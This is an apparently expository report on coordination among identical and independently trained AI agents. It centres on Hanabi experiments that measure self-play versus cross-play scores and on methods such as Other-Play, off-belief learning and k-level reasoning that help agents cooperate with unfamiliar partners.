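# Coordination among identical and independently trained AI agents

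## What it means for agents to be identical or independently trained

Coordination among AI agents is the problem of getting several AI systems to act in ways that fit together. An agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Groups of agents already move goods around automated warehouses, and developers now also build teams of language models that split up a programming job. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes teams whose members cross-check one another's work.

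A group of AI agents can consist of many copies of one trained system or of systems that were trained separately. Using copies is cheaper. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of a single training run over millions of instances.

Two agents might split a small software job and work at the same time without talking. One writes a function that looks up a customer's record, and the other writes the code that calls it. The halves fit only if both agents make the same guesses about unspecified details, such as the function's name, the order of its inputs, and how it writes a date. Two copies of one model have a good chance of guessing alike, and two models from different companies probably have a lower chance. But if each pair then checks the finished program for bugs, the copies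 may do worse, since a bug that one overlooks may well be overlooked by the other. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports a roughly similar pattern, with teams of different models scoring lower on coordination than teams of copies but mostly higher on the basic tasks.

### Policies, weights and prompts

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action based on everything it has observed so far. Usually the rule gives a probability for each action instead of a single choice. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by trial and error. It acts, receives observations and a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy to increase its expected total reward. Game-playing agents trained this way typically start from random behaviour, with no knowledge of how people play.

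A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing, and then usually train further to follow instructions. Its weights are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, which training adjusts and which normally stay fixed afterwards. The prompt is the text an instance receives before it responds, which includes its instructions, role and task, and often a record of what has happened so far.

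*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a language-model agent as a policy $\pi_\theta$, determined by its weights $\theta$. Given an input $c$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$. Two copies of an agent share the same policy but can receive different inputs, which gives the action distributions $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_1)$ and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_2)$. Two independently trained agents have policies $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_\phi$ from separate training runs, and they may respond differently even to the same input.

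### Self-play and cross-play

Reinforcement learning for cooperative games usually relies on self-play, in which an agent trains with a partner that runs the same policy or learns alongside it. A single learning process controls all the players and searches for the joint behaviour with the highest score. Often the players share one set of weights, so the agent's training partner is itself (*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, 2023). In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) shared weights for one of their agents but gave each player an identifying number as input, so that the players could still specialise to some degree. Two players with different weights also count as self-play partners if they trained together. Partners can therefore coordinate perfectly without being identical, because each has adjusted to the other.

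Chance partly determines how agents trained together learn to coordinate. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that avoid colliding if they both swerve left or both swerve right. A pair that trains together settles on one side at random and avoids crashing. Another training run may settle on the other side, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

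The side the robots swerve to is a convention. A convention is a regularity that gives an action a meaning partners rely on, and it is arbitrary because other regularities would work too. Examples include driving on the left and, in a card game, the understanding that a hint about a card's colour means "play this one now". Bard and colleagues caution that the policies they trained contain no explicit list of conventions, and that the word is only a convenient way of talking about parts of a policy that fit together.

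Cross-play reveals clashing conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs, with no chance to adapt to each other beforehand. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used it as an inexpensive substitute for tests with people, reasoning that agents which cannot cooperate with others trained by the same method are unlikely to cooperate with less similar partners. They were interested in zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate well from the first game with a partner never met in training.

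Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the scores out. Let $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ be the expected total reward when one policy takes the first seat in a two-player game and another takes the second. Training run $i$ produces a policy for each seat, $\pi_i^1$ and $\pi_i^2$. The cross-play score of runs $i$ and $j$ averages the two ways of mixing them:

$$XP(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2) + J(\pi_j^1, \pi_i^2)\right]$$

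With $S$ runs, the scores fill a square table. The average self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, where each run meets itself, and the average cross-play score is the mean of the $S(S-1)$ remaining cells. The self-play–cross-play gap is the difference:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i XP(i,i) \;-\; \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} XP(i,j)$$

Suppose we train the swerving robots in four runs, scoring 1 for passing safely and 0 for a crash. Three runs settle on swerving right and one on swerving left. Every diagonal cell holds 1. Of the twelve other cells, the six that pair two right-swerving runs hold 1, and the six that involve the left-swerving run hold 0. The average self-play score is 1 and the average cross-play score is 0.5, a gap of 0.5.

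A large gap between agents' scores with copies of themselves and with independently trained partners suggests that they rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training. A small gap is harder to interpret, because agents that play badly with everybody have one too. Wolski and colleagues therefore excluded every version of their training code with a low self-play score before comparing the rest. Separate runs also sometimes produce the same behaviour. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that simulated drivers from five separate training runs did about as well with one another as with themselves, presumably because a road network leaves fewer choices to convention than an open floor does. Separate training makes a clash of conventions possible, but how likely it is depends on how many equally good solutions the task has and whether anything steers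 the runs towards one of them.

### Degrees of sameness

Most real groups of agents fall somewhere between fully identical and fully independent. The closest to identical are two instances with the same weights and the same prompt. Even these need not act alike, because a language model usually draws its words at random from probabilities determined by its weights and prompt. If each instance independently picks "left" with probability $p$ and "right" otherwise, they match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 82 per cent when $p$ is 0.9 but only 50 per cent when $p$ is 0.5. Copies that choose independently therefore match reliably only when they strongly favour one option.

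Copies are instances that run the same trained weights, whatever text each has in front of it. Copies in a team usually have different prompts. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, studied teams whose members ran one base model and differed only in persona and objective. Copies also diverge unintentionally as each one accumulates its own record of messages and results.

Models from the same developer, or built on the same base model (the network after its training on general text), are one step further from being identical. A developer may release a model in several sizes or tune one base model for different jobs. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* orders such cases by how much the models differ, from the same architecture and size with different weights, to different sizes within a family, to different models altogether. Models from the same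 family can also behave more alike. When *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) mixed three model families in debating teams, two members from the same family agreed more than two from different families.

Agents can also be trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random-number generator. In language model pre-training, the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data (*PolyPythias*, 2025). In reinforcement learning, it also affects which actions the agent tries. Researchers who work on games mostly mean that only the seed differs when they call agents independently trained. Some of them distinguish intra-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs of one algorithm, from inter-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents trained with different algorithms.

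Treutlein and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which designers may agree on the high-level idea behind a learning method but may not share seeds, parameters or code. To test whether varying only the seed is misleading, Wolski and colleagues varied code-level details of one training method in one game. Agents from different versions of the code cooperated about as well as agents from different seeds of a single version, which is reassuring for that setting. For language models, the seed may matter less as the models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models from different seeds diverge during training, and that the larger ones then slowly become more similar again while the smallest never do.

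Language models from different developers may differ in architecture, data and tuning, but the term "independently trained" implies less separation between them than between game-playing agents. Hammond and colleagues note how much the training data of large models overlaps. Two models from rival companies, for example, have both learned from their training text that Americans drive on the right. Two reinforcement-learning agents that began from random weights have no such shared knowledge, even if the same code produced them. Rival language models may well share more conventions than two runs of one game-playing algorithm.

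So the degrees of similarity do not line up neatly on a single scale, and there is some evidence that the biggest step is the one away from exact sameness. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tuned small language models to favour a particular animal, had them generate lists of numbers, and trained other models on those numbers. The preference carried over, most strongly between versions of the same model. Among recipients in one model family that ended up favouring the animal more than any untreated control did, the median rise in the probability of naming it was 35 percentage points where sender and recipient started from the same model, and 6 where they shared initial weights but had read their data in a different order. It was under 1 where weights and order both differed, and about 2 where the models differed in size. This measures how easily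 one model picks up another's traits, not how well the two cooperate, but it is a reason not to treat a slightly different version of a model as almost a copy.

### Interests, conventions and mistakes

A group needs a common interest, common conventions, and members who make different mistakes. How similar the members are affects each of these differently, and many everyday groups have one but lack another.

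A British driver and a French driver meet on a narrow lane without signs. Both want to pass safely, but each pulls over to the side used in their own country, so they still block each other. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, and use "conflict" for failures among agents whose goals differ. They also tested a similar case with language models. When one model had been trained on the American rule for making way for emergency vehicles and the other on the Indian rule, the pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

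Agents can understand each other well and still have opposing goals. Two bidders at an auction speak the same language, know the rules and can read each other's raised hands, but only one can take the painting home. Hammond and colleagues call such goals symmetric, since each bidder wants the prize for itself, whereas team-mates who win or lose together have identical goals. Copies of a model can also have opposing goals, for example when one negotiates for a buyer and the other for the seller. Sharing weights makes agents alike, but the prompt, or the reward during training, largely determines whether they are on the same side.

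Now imagine two proofreaders who learned to spell from the same teacher. They want the same clean page and use the same marks in the margin. If the teacher had a word wrong, neither will correct it, and the second reading of that word was a waste of time. Suppose each reader misses a given error with probability $p$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. Both miss it with probability

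$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two readers each miss an item with probability $p = 0.1$, the chance that both miss it is 1 per cent if their misses are unrelated, 5.5 per cent if the correlation $\rho$ between their misses is 0.5, and 10 per cent if $\rho = 1$, in which case the second reader catches nothing the first missed. Agents have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong on the same items, often with the same wrong answer. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of problem if a few similar models come to power most agents.

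Agents don't always have to give up independent judgement to match each other's choices. Accountants from different firms, for example, follow the same double-entry rules and still catch each other's mistakes. But agents that get both their conventions and their mistakes from the same training may lose some independence.

Similarity does not always help agents coordinate. Two people who meet in a corridor may have the same interest and habits, and still block each other because both step towards the window. This is anti-coordination, a situation in which agents gain by choosing different actions. To resolve it, they need symmetry breaking, which means settling on one of several equivalent options or roles. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a particular difficulty for copies. When an agent predicts the action of a partner who reasons exactly as it does, the prediction is its own action, which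 doesn't help it decide who should step aside.

Some biological collectives grow from a single founder, as an animal's body grows from one fertilised egg, and others form when separate individuals join. A general idea in biology is that the first kind, called clonal, integrate more readily than the second, called aggregative, because their members more easily divide work, avoid conflict and act as one unit. Copies of a model look much like the descendants of one founder, and separately trained agents look like strangers who have joined up. It is hard to say in the abstract whether copies also integrate more readily, so this report examines the cases before judging the idea.

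## Hanabi: agents that score 24 with their training partner and 2.5 with a stranger

Cooperative games are a good way to measure how much coordination suffers when agents train separately. Every player receives the same reward, so conflicting interests cannot explain a bad result. Hu and colleagues separately trained twelve agents to play the card game Hanabi, which has a top score of 25. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. The researchers attribute the gap to arbitrary choices that differ between training runs, and they illustrate the problem with a one-move game.

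### The lever game

Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers are indistinguishable, so two strangers can only pick at random, and they match one time in ten. Hu and colleagues then reduce the reward for matching on one lever from 1 point to 0.9.

Suppose that early in self-play both players happen to pull lever 4 slightly more often than the rest. Lever 4 then earns a point slightly more often, so the learning process shifts both players towards it, which makes it earn a point more often still. Soon both pull lever 4 every time, and they stay there because no other lever gives more than 1 point. Another run may arrive at lever 7 in the same way. When agents from two such runs meet, each has settled on one of the nine levers that give 1 point. The chance that they settled on the same one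 is 1/9, so their expected reward is about 0.11.

Strangers do far better with the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that a player can single out from the payments alone. Suppose each player pulls it with probability $p$ and otherwise picks at random among the other nine. Their expected reward is

$$0.9\,p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}$$

The first term covers the games in which both agents pull the 0.9 lever, and the second covers those in which both choose one of the other nine and happen to match. The sum is 0.11 when $p = 0$ and 0.9 when $p = 1$, and it never exceeds 0.9 in between. Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random seeds. Self-play agents earned 1 point in training but failed with strangers, while agents trained with the researchers' method, Other-Play, earned 0.9 with both training partners and strangers.

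Whether the 0.9 lever is the right choice depends on who the stranger is. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, an agent that expects self-play agents as partners should pull a lever worth 1, since those partners never pull the 0.9 lever. Suppose a share $q$ of possible partners always pull the 0.9 lever and the rest come from self-play. The 0.9 lever then earns $0.9q$ on average and any other lever earns $(1-q)/9$, so the 0.9 lever is better once $q$ exceeds about 11 per cent.

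Self-play has worked better in chess, Go and poker. MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain the difference in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play that reaches a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) yields a strategy with a guaranteed minimum result against any opponent. Coordination games offer no such guarantee, which is why the swerving robots could train perfectly and still crash.

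### How a hint acquires a private meaning

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The group tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card in the stacks. The game is difficult because players see everyone's cards except their own.

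On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card, or tries to play one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in another player's hand. The group starts with eight information tokens. Each hint uses one, and each discard recovers one. If a player plays a card that does not fit on its stack, the group loses one of its three lives, and under the published rules a group that loses all three scores zero.

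Bard and colleagues calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If your partner tells you that one of your cards is red while the red stack is still empty, the hint doesn't include the card's rank, but the card is probably the red 1, because your partner is unlikely to spend a token on a red card you can't use yet. Even beginners make such inferences in their first game, because they assume that their partner is trying to help.

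Agents that learn by self-play don't start with that assumption. To them a hint is one action among many, and its meaning depends entirely on what the partner does next. If one player happens to hint blue when the other's first card is useless, and the other happens to discard that card, the learning process reinforces both actions. After millions of games, "blue" may reliably mean "discard your first card". This does no harm as long as both players learned it together.

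Hu and colleagues found that one self-play agent hinted the fifth colour to get its partner to discard the first card in its hand, while an agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Such pairs quickly lose all three lives. Bard and colleagues had earlier found two agents with similar scores, one using colour hints to mark the fourth card as safe to discard and the other using them to show which card to play.

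*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) points out that a lower score after a change of partner is evidence that some convention existed, but doesn't show which one. Hu and colleagues found their examples of conventions by letting agents play 1,000 games with their training partners and counting how often each action followed each hint.

### Other-Play

Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so swapping red and blue throughout the deck does not change the game. Such a relabelling is called a symmetry. Formally, it is a one-to-one mapping $\phi$ of the game's states, observations and actions onto themselves that leaves every probability and reward unchanged. The set of all symmetries is $\Phi$. It contains every reshuffling of the nine levers that pay 1 in the lever game, and the 120 ways to reorder the five colours in Hanabi.

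An agent breaks this symmetry when, for example, it gives a blue hint one meaning and a red hint another. Self-play allows this freely, since its objective is simply the joint policy $\pi$ with the highest expected score:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$$

Hu and colleagues replace the known partner with one whose policy has undergone a random relabelling:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

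The expectation weights all the symmetries equally. In the lever game, the policy "both pull lever 4" scores 1 under the self-play objective. Under Other-Play, the relabelling moves the partner's choice to any of the nine equivalent levers, so the same policy scores 1/9. The 0.9 lever has no equivalents, so relabelling leaves it unchanged and the policy "both pull the 0.9 lever" scores 0.9 under both objectives.

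This takes only a small change to training. At the start of every game, the program randomly reorders the colours for each player separately, and each player sees and acts in its own recoloured version. A hint that one player gives as blue may reach the other as green in one game and white in the next, so the agents can't develop a private meaning for blue. They can still develop meanings that depend on a card's rank or position, or on what a colour hint literally reveals. Since the recolouring happens outside the learning algorithm, researchers can add it to any self-play method.

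Hu and colleagues also argue that Other-Play is the method on which separate designers should agree. Picture two firms that must each choose a learning rule, meaning a procedure that takes a game and returns a policy. The firms share no labels for the levers or colours. Whatever policy a rule returns, it is therefore just as likely to return any relabelled version of that policy, and each firm in effect fields an even mixture of all the versions, $\pi_\Phi$. The researchers prove that two such mixtures earn exactly the Other-Play score of the policy behind them:

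$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big) = J\big(\pi^1_\Phi, \pi^2_\Phi\big)$$

Other-Play picks the policy with the highest score of this kind, so if one firm uses it, the other can't gain by using anything else. Hu and colleagues call this a meta-equilibrium, an equilibrium between learning rules rather than moves.

The argument requires the designers to know the symmetries in advance and supply them to the algorithm. Hanabi's symmetries follow from its rules, but people may be unable to list those of a messier task.

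The proof also takes for granted that Other-Play has only one best policy, but Treutlein and colleagues constructed a game where it has two. Two players each pull one of two levers, twice. A match earns 1, a mismatch loses 1, and after the first round each player sees what the other pulled. They have no way to tell the levers apart at first, so both pull at random. If they match, they can then both repeat their choice or both switch. If they don't match, they pull at random again. Both plans earn 0.5 on average, and Other-Play rates them as equally good. But if an agent that repeats is paired with one that switches, they will mismatch after every first-round match and average −0.5.

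Treutlein and colleagues fixed the method by adding a rule for breaking ties between equally good policies, and proved the new version optimal. They were still dissatisfied, because designers who share an arbitrary tie-breaking rule have already agreed on a convention, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without one.

### Twelve models per method

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play in two-player Hanabi by building on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for the game. During training, SAD also shows each agent the move its partner rated best, which may differ from the move the partner made in order to explore. The researchers combined SAD with Other-Play, with an auxiliary task, and with both. In the auxiliary task, the agent predicts whether each card is playable, discardable or unknown.

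They trained twelve models with each of the four methods, using three random seeds for each of four network architectures. The architectures had one or two fully connected layers before the memory layers, with or without a shortcut around the memory layers. Every model then played 10,000 games with every other model trained by the same method. The table gives the average scores, and its last column leaves out the model that did worst with the others.

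| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The four methods' self-play scores lie within 0.16 points of one another, so they look about equally good by that measure, but their cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07.

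In the last column, dropping one of the twelve models raises the Other-Play average by almost 3 points and the auxiliary-task average by more than 3. Those averages imply that the dropped model in each group scored only about half a point with the other eleven. Both models could play Hanabi, since all the models scored close to 24 with their own training partners, but each had presumably learned a code that no other model in its group used.

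Other-Play can't rule such codes out. One agent in the Other-Play group used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This rule treats all colours alike, so recolouring the deck doesn't prevent it. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the gap of more than 8 points that remains under Other-Play alone comes from this sort of tie between equally good policies rather than from imperfect training.

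Broken colour symmetry explains only part of the collapse. The auxiliary task does not target colour, yet on its own it helped more than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think it works by encouraging agents to rely on the literal information in hints. The two remedies seem to address different parts of the problem, since combining them worked better than using either alone and removed most of the penalty from the worst model.

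### A test with twenty people

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an agent trained with Other-Play and the auxiliary task, and one with a strong self-play agent from earlier work. The researchers varied the order and told the players nothing about either agent. To limit the role of luck, they had both agents play the same 20 decks, with a different person playing each deck with each agent.

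People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 decks, lower on 3 and the same on 2, which would be unlikely if the agents were equally good partners (p = 0.004). The researchers let players keep their points after losing the last life, so both averages are higher than they would be under the published rules, which give zero. The sample is small, and one game per person gave people no chance to get used to an agent. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) avoids recruiting players by testing agents with artificial stand-ins for people, built from a record of more than 100,000 human games.

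### How large the collapse is

The self-play agent in the human test scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with other agents that differed from it only in seed, a much smaller drop than the headline fall from 23.97 to 2.52.

This may be partly because the twelve models differed in architecture as well as seed. Among the agents trained with SAD and Other-Play, the three with the simplest network cooperated with one another almost perfectly. Scores fell as the networks became more complicated and different strategies emerged. There may be fewer codes that a small network can learn.

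But architecture cannot explain why the plain SAD agents did so badly, because they failed with every other SAD agent, including those with the same architecture and a different seed. The agent that scored 20.99 must have had some other advantage. Hu and colleagues took it from the published models of *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), partly because of its high cross-play score. That paper reports that the auxiliary task gave a substantial boost in the two-player game, so the agent had probably trained with that task. The fairer comparison is then with the auxiliary-task group, which averaged 17.65, or 21.09 without its worst model. If so, varying the architecture lowers the score by a few points, mostly because of one odd model, and the much larger drop to 2.52 comes from plain SAD.

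Other experiments suggest that the training method matters a great deal. Bard and colleagues trained agents with two methods, changing only the seed between runs of each. With ACHA, which gives agents a memory of past observations, the ten best runs all reached about 20 points or more in two-player self-play, but their scores dropped sharply when they played with one another, in some cases to almost nothing. With Rainbow, whose agents remember only the last action, separate runs learned nearly the same strategy. Rainbow agents gave colour hints three to four times less often than ACHA agents, and mostly hinted ranks to signal that the newest card was playable. The rules fix the order of the ranks, which leaves less room for two runs to differ. Hu and colleagues similarly found that two separately trained populations of four agents scored about 20 with each other, largely because they seldom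 used colour hints.

Small differences between training runs seem to matter less once a method steers the runs towards the same solution. Wolski and colleagues trained agents to play the cooperative game Yokai using eleven versions of the code for one such method, Other-Play. Agents from different seeds of the same version scored an average of 4.89 when playing together, and agents from different versions scored 4.85, even though the versions included two types of network.

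*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing one number in a standard learning algorithm can let agents play almost as well with strangers as with their training partners. The number is the size of the entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many actions instead of committing to one. In the two-player game, agents trained with a bonus of 0.01 scored 24.51 with their training partners (self-play) and 15.45 with agents trained from other random seeds (cross-play). With a bonus of 0.05, they scored 24.48 and 24.45. The effect was even larger in the four-player game, where the self-play and cross-play scores were 24.59 and 0.31 at 0.01, and 24.34 and 24.10 at 0.05.

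As with the levers, a code starts as a slight, accidental preference that both players happen to share. A large entropy bonus keeps pulling such preferences back towards an even spread before they can reinforce each other. Forkel and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the training, with a large enough bonus, always arrives at the same policy, which treats symmetric options alike. After training, each agent always takes its most probable action, which recovers most of the points it would have lost by acting randomly. Unlike Other-Play, the method needs no list of symmetries.

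This fits the view that broken symmetries cause the collapse, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of other differences between runs. If all runs end at one policy, every difference disappears, including codes like "any colour means play your fifth card" that break no colour symmetry.

The scores of Hu and colleagues date from 2020, and the best two-player cross-play results have improved considerably since. Off-belief learning, a method covered in the next section, reached 23.76 in 2021, and a successor reached 24.30 in 2022. Forkel and colleagues raised the best score to 24.46 in 2025, using a slightly different network from the one above. These scores are not strictly comparable with the 22.07 that Hu and colleagues obtained with their best method, because their agents differed in architecture as well as seed, while the newer agents differed only in seed. But the newer agents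 score almost as well with a partner from another training run as with their own.

A large entropy bonus can also stop agents from learning good strategies. Forkel and colleagues describe a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off for free, give up points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. The light works only if both know which setting means "cat", so strangers should show the animal instead. When showing it takes 3 points off the score, agents trained with a large bonus learn to do so and earn 7. When it takes off 8, showing the animal would still earn 2, but the agents end the game for 1 point. The bonus keeps Bob's guesses partly random during training, so Alice learns that she can't count on him to name an animal he has just seen. In Yokai, the gap between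 self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

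## Training agents to cooperate with strangers

Researchers who want separately trained agents to cooperate can change how an agent interprets its partner's actions, or change which partners it trains with. Work on interpretation has centred on Hanabi, where each player must infer hidden cards from what the other does. Work on the choice of training partners has centred on Overcooked, a cooking game where both players see the whole kitchen but can still get in each other's way.

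### Off-belief learning

Agents develop private codes in self-play because each learns what its partner's hints mean while the partner learns how it responds to them. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents this by having the agent interpret every past action as if a fixed base policy had produced it. When the agent plans ahead, however, it expects both players to follow the policy it is learning.

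Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy and $\pi_1$ the policy being learned. Let $\tau$ be everything that has happened in the game, including the hidden cards, and $\tau^i$ the part that player $i$ has seen. Given what it has seen, the agent assigns each possible $\tau$ the probability $b_0(\tau \mid \tau^i)$ that it would have if both players had followed $\pi_0$ until now, and values its situation at

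$$\sum_{\tau} b_0(\tau \mid \tau^i)\; V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$$

where $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the expected score if both players follow $\pi_1$ from that point on.

At level 1, the base policy picks moves at random. A random player hints blue about as often when your first card is useless as when it is precious, so under this assumption you learn almost nothing from a blue hint except which of your cards are blue. An agent that interprets hints this way can't learn that blue means "discard your first card". It still learns to give useful hints, because it expects that a partner who knows a card is the red 1 will play it.

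Hu and colleagues prove that each base policy leads to exactly one learned policy. They reason backwards from the last turn, where the base policy fixes the probabilities of the hidden cards, so each action has a definite expected score. Equally good actions get equal probability. This determines the value of each action on the turn before, and so on back to the start. Separate training runs should therefore arrive at the same policy, apart from noise.

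The researchers tried the method on the game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The pair loses 5 points if Alice shows Bob the animal and earns 10 if he guesses right. Self-play agents learned to signal with the free light, and pairs from separate runs earned 10 about half the time and lost 10 the rest. Off-belief agents showed the animal and earned 5 with every partner. The researchers also tried an older approach from behavioural game theory, in which an agent learns the best response to a partner it assumes has always acted at random and always will. That agent ended the game for 1 point, because showing the animal doesn't help a partner who guesses at random.

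Off-belief learning needs players to take turns. In the lever game, neither player has seen the other act, so the method has no past actions to reinterpret and is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues point out that designers can have one player move first in training, out of the other's sight. This would still fail in the lever game, because a player who assumes the other pulled at random expects 0.1 from any lever worth 1 and only 0.09 from the lever worth 0.9, so it avoids the one lever on which strangers could agree.

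### How later levels bring conventions back

To train level 2, the researchers repeat the process with level 1 as the base policy. A level 2 agent interprets past hints as coming from a player who gives useful information, so when its partner points to a card, it can infer that the card is probably worth playing. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. The agents acquire conventions, but each level's conventions follow from the level below, and the bottom level is the same in every run.

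Hu and colleagues trained each level of two-player Hanabi agents five times. They tested the agents in self-play, in cross-play and with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that marks playable cards by hinting their rank. Colour Bot does the same with colours, because it earned extra reward for colour hints early in training. Clone Bot learned to imitate people from games on an online board-game site. The table gives average scores out of 25 and includes Other-Play agents with the same network for comparison.

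| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Colour Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

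Level 1 scores almost 21 without any private code, which is a good estimate of the score that the literal content of hints allows in this game. It knows both the colour and rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards it plays. It knows only the rank of another 28 per cent, and the researchers found on inspection that those cards were safe whatever their colour. The higher levels know less about the cards they play and rely more on inference.

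The gap between self-play and cross-play is below 0.4 points at every level. In three-player Hanabi, level 4 scored 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play.

### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning is the older approach that failed in the game with the pet. A level 1 agent learns the best response to a random player, a level 2 agent learns the best response to level 1, and so on. Hu and colleagues found that it reached only about 17 points in Hanabi. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) showed that training the levels one after another caused much of this poor performance.

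When an agent at one level trains with a partner that no longer changes, it learns that partner's quirks. Cui and colleagues' level 5 agents scored 22.77 with their level 4 training partners but 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. They lost all three lives in about 20 per cent of games with the unfamiliar agents, compared with 0.4 per cent with their training partners.

The researchers then trained all five levels at the same time for 24 hours. Each level learned with a partner that started nearly random and kept changing, so it had less chance to rely on any one of its partner's quirks. Self-play and cross-play scores rose to 22.29 and 22.14. Adding one more agent, trained as the best response to the whole hierarchy, raised them to 23.40 and 23.29.

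K-level reasoning scores a little lower in cross-play than off-belief learning, but it is simpler. Off-belief learning has to restart the game from imagined hands of cards, which requires control of a simulator, while k-level reasoning only needs ordinary games. Cui and colleagues report a better score for k-level reasoning with Clone Bot, 16.59 against 16.00 for off-belief level 4. The original off-belief paper gives 16.76, so the two methods are probably about equal on that test.

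### The convention gap

Scores don't show how much players read into each other's hints. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure it by comparing how often plays fail with how often they should fail if hints meant only what they literally say. For each of $N$ cards played, let $\hat{p}_i$ be the probability of failure given only the literal hints and the cards in view, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. Then

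$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

Suppose hints have told you that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. Given the cards you can see, your card could be any of eight copies. One is a red 2 and two are blue 4s, so playing it would fail with probability 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in this position failed only 10% of the time, the gap between the calculated and actual failure rates would be 52.5 percentage points.

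Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if a partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices literally reveal. A nonzero gap therefore means that the choices carried more information than that, though not necessarily through an agreed code, since a partner who simply tends to hint playable cards also produces a positive gap. A zero gap proves little, because a player who only plays cards certain to fit has a gap of zero whatever the partner is trying to signal.

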